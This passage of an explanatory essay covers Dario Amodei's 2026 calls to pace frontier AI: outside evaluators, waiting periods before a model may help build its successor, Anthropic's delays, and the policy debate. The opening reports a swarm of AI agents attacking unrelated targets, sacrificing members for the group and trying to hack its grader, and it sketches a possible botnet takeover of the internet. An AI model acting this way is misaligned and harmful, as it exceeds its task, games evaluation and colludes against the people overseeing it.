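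His second was the attack on Hugging Face. During a cybersecurity test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, without being told to. Some sacrificed themselves so the group could succeed, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader" that scored its performance. According to Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI had spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and noticed this only after the attack.

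Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same tendencies might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This guess is unusually specific, and the earliest date it allows is March 2027. He also thought it would be a mistake to blame only OpenAI, because similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

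Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when others first proposed one, because researchers could have done little with the time. Models then could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree. He compares studying their dangers to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, so an extra year or two would now be useful.

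He also wrote that society "must have a say" in how people use the technology, and that a slower pace would leave more time for public debate. This partly answers the objection that nobody has consented to the risk, but he did not propose that companies wait for the outcome of the debate.

Amodei's plan had three steps.

1. Every leading AI company would give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, roughly the access an employee has. They would check that the company keeps its safety promises, and they would examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei's precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.
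2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because the law makes it difficult for competitors to coordinate.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify that the other side was complying.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, inspection by evaluators. They can check whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down, but they don't slow development themselves, and in September Anthropic had not yet agreed to delay. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, wrote that no AI company had committed to unilateral measures before, but called the measures modest.

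### November: a speed limit on self-improvement

On November 30 Amodei outlined a federal law with five parts. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model (one of the most advanced) when they began training it and when they began using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organizations would test the models, and embedded evaluators would become compulsory. Companies would have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. The government could hold back models whose safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities.

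In June, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a model's release, and in November he extended this to training and internal use. The broader power would largely meet Amadori's objection within the United States, but not worldwide.

Amodei's most original proposal is a waiting period before a company can use a new model to develop its successor. He points out that companies have used AI in their own research for years, for example to write code that filters data. But a future model might build its successor, which would build its own, without any person understanding how. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to allow it. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. If a company finished a much stronger model on March 1, its researchers could keep using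 the old model, but they could not use the new one to develop its successor until at least the end of April.

According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules than the federal law in most areas. He also wants injured people to keep their right to sue, so a company that obeyed the safety law could still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness. These terms would make the law harder on Anthropic, which would have to follow rules from several governments and could still lose in court.

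### What Anthropic did on its own

Anthropic adopted parts of the plan before anyone required it to. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including some of the most senior people working on capabilities. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January.

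Anthropic also adopted a waiting period, but it lasts only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days he recommended for everyone, and attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei called the period an experiment and said that Anthropic might lengthen it. The company had some reason to hurry, because METR, which began assessing its safety practices that autumn, had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

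Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates how much time these measures would gain. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) assumes that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
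|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are middle estimates from a very wide range. The second milestone moves further than the first because the wait applies again to each new model.

In Lifland's model, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei called the same delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both may be right, since Anthropic could lose a good part of its lead in six weeks without much change in when dangerous AI arrives.

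The measures are also too small to delay medicine much. On the assumptions used earlier, even a 90-day delay to every cure would need to reduce the risk of extinction by only about 0.19 percentage points to save more lives than were lost to the delay.

Some of Anthropic's staff wanted to go further. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cites reporting that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees think their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones.

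### The race argument and China

Amodei still makes the race argument, but he now uses it to decide how far to slow down. In a passage from his September essay quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), he writes that American companies' lead over authoritarian regimes, chiefly China's, limits how much democracies can slow down. If they slowed by more than that lead allows, Chinese projects would overtake them.

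He still wants to protect that lead by restricting China's access to chips. In June he called two pending bills on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment a good first step, and in November he backed them and a third. He also wanted the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety, and he praised the White House for arranging a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. China might reasonably hesitate to cooperate with a country that is trying to keep it behind.

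Lifland would act in a different order, pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. If China insisted on racing, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a response to Amodei's June essay, also argues that democracies can't manage the danger alone, and proposes a United Nations process for verifying what countries do with frontier AI.

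Amodei still opposes this kind of pause. In November he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", but didn't say what evidence would change his mind.

Amodei thinks a leading company has more influence over its competitors' safety practices, but he conceded, as Anthropic's critics argue, that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz thinks the influence isn't worth the acceleration, because he considers even the best current safety practices inadequate.

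### How far he changed his mind

Amodei attributes the change to new evidence. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning sign"* (2026) covers a September interview in which he said the speed of AI's progress showed that the industry needed to slow down. In the accompanying video, he says he had not appreciated how fast AI would progress. His earlier writing partly supports this explanation. In June he said that stronger measures might soon be necessary, and he asked for them after the attack on Hugging Face.

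The faster progress should have surprised Amodei less than it did. In January he had written that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work on its next models, and that powerful AI might be only a year or two away. The Hugging Face attack was better evidence of something new, because the misbehavior he described then came mostly from laboratory tests.

Both of his reasons also concern how dangerous AI has become, whereas in January he argued that a substantial slowdown was impossible. More danger makes a slowdown more desirable, but it doesn't make competitors or China more willing to take part. He most likely changed his position because he came to think other companies would agree. Employees of several companies had signed the July letter, and the leaders of three competitors endorsed the September essay within nine hours. If so, the critics were right that his January position understated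 what was possible, and he might have found some support by asking earlier.

The change is still smaller than it looks. In January, Amodei had already allowed for a "slight moderation" that used up part of the democracies' lead, and a wait of 60 to 90 days for each much stronger model probably fits that description. But he now considers slowing down urgent, wants the law to enforce it, and has begun doing it at his own company before his competitors agreed to.

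His new position also fits his optimism. If AI reached critical levels of capability a year or two later, his forecast of cures in 5 to 10 years would become roughly 6 to 12. He has not said whether the forecast already allows for a slowdown.

### Support and the charge of regulatory capture

According to Berkowitz, Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right" on the day the September essay was published, although he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman agreed that companies need to "pace the frontier". The same day, *Fortune* released an interview in which Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Demis Hassabis was more guarded, writing that "the details need working through, but the direction is correct".

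The companies gave up little by agreeing on a direction. Berkowitz suggests that they may have seen publicly supporting safety as the only way to avoid a harsher crackdown, and Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing for a forced pause. On September 29 the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. On November 30 Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, under which companies would prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Hassabis supported British Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

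David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, attacked the plan from the start. In September he dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks preferred to discipline AI companies through product liability. After the November essay, he argued that large companies could absorb the cost of the rules, but that they would not work for the many small custom models businesses use.

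His point about small models is weak, because Amodei's June proposal covered only models above a computing threshold and his November principles concern frontier models. It is stronger for a new company trying to reach the frontier, which would need to pay for evaluators and audits before it had much revenue. On liability, Amodei answers that companies need both lawsuits and regulation. Courts act after the harm, and a company that caused a catastrophe might not be able to pay for the damage.

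Anthropic's motives are harder to judge. A waiting period would most hurt companies whose models already speed up their research, including Anthropic. But a rule that slows every company equally also helps the leader stay ahead. Some people who want regulation are also suspicious of Anthropic's motives. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to decide the rules.

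### Whether anyone else will slow down

Safety advocates welcomed parts of the November plan. Lifland supports the risk assessments, the testing and the embedded evaluators, and he wants the waiting period to be longer. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than ask officials to judge whether each model's safeguards are adequate. Amodei's approach depends on those judgments, and Lifland expects people to dispute them because nobody can yet measure the risks well. A cap would be easier to check, but it would also slow harmless research.

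Twelve days before the essay, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing meant or how to enforce it. He prefers pacing to a pause because he thinks companies might resume from a pause in a worse position. Amodei's waiting period is at least specific enough to enforce, provided an evaluator inside the company can see which models its researchers are using.

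So far only Anthropic has announced a waiting period. Constantin reports that the day before the announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the progress of its Gemini models. If competitors keep using their newest models immediately, waiting will put Anthropic at a disadvantage and slow the industry only slightly. Amodei seems to accept this, since he wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

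No such law exists. In September, neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), and eleven weeks later VandeHei and Allen found no new laws or real enforcement. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the reception outside Anthropic on December 1 as chilly. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, notes that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. They may be more willing to regulate but would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.
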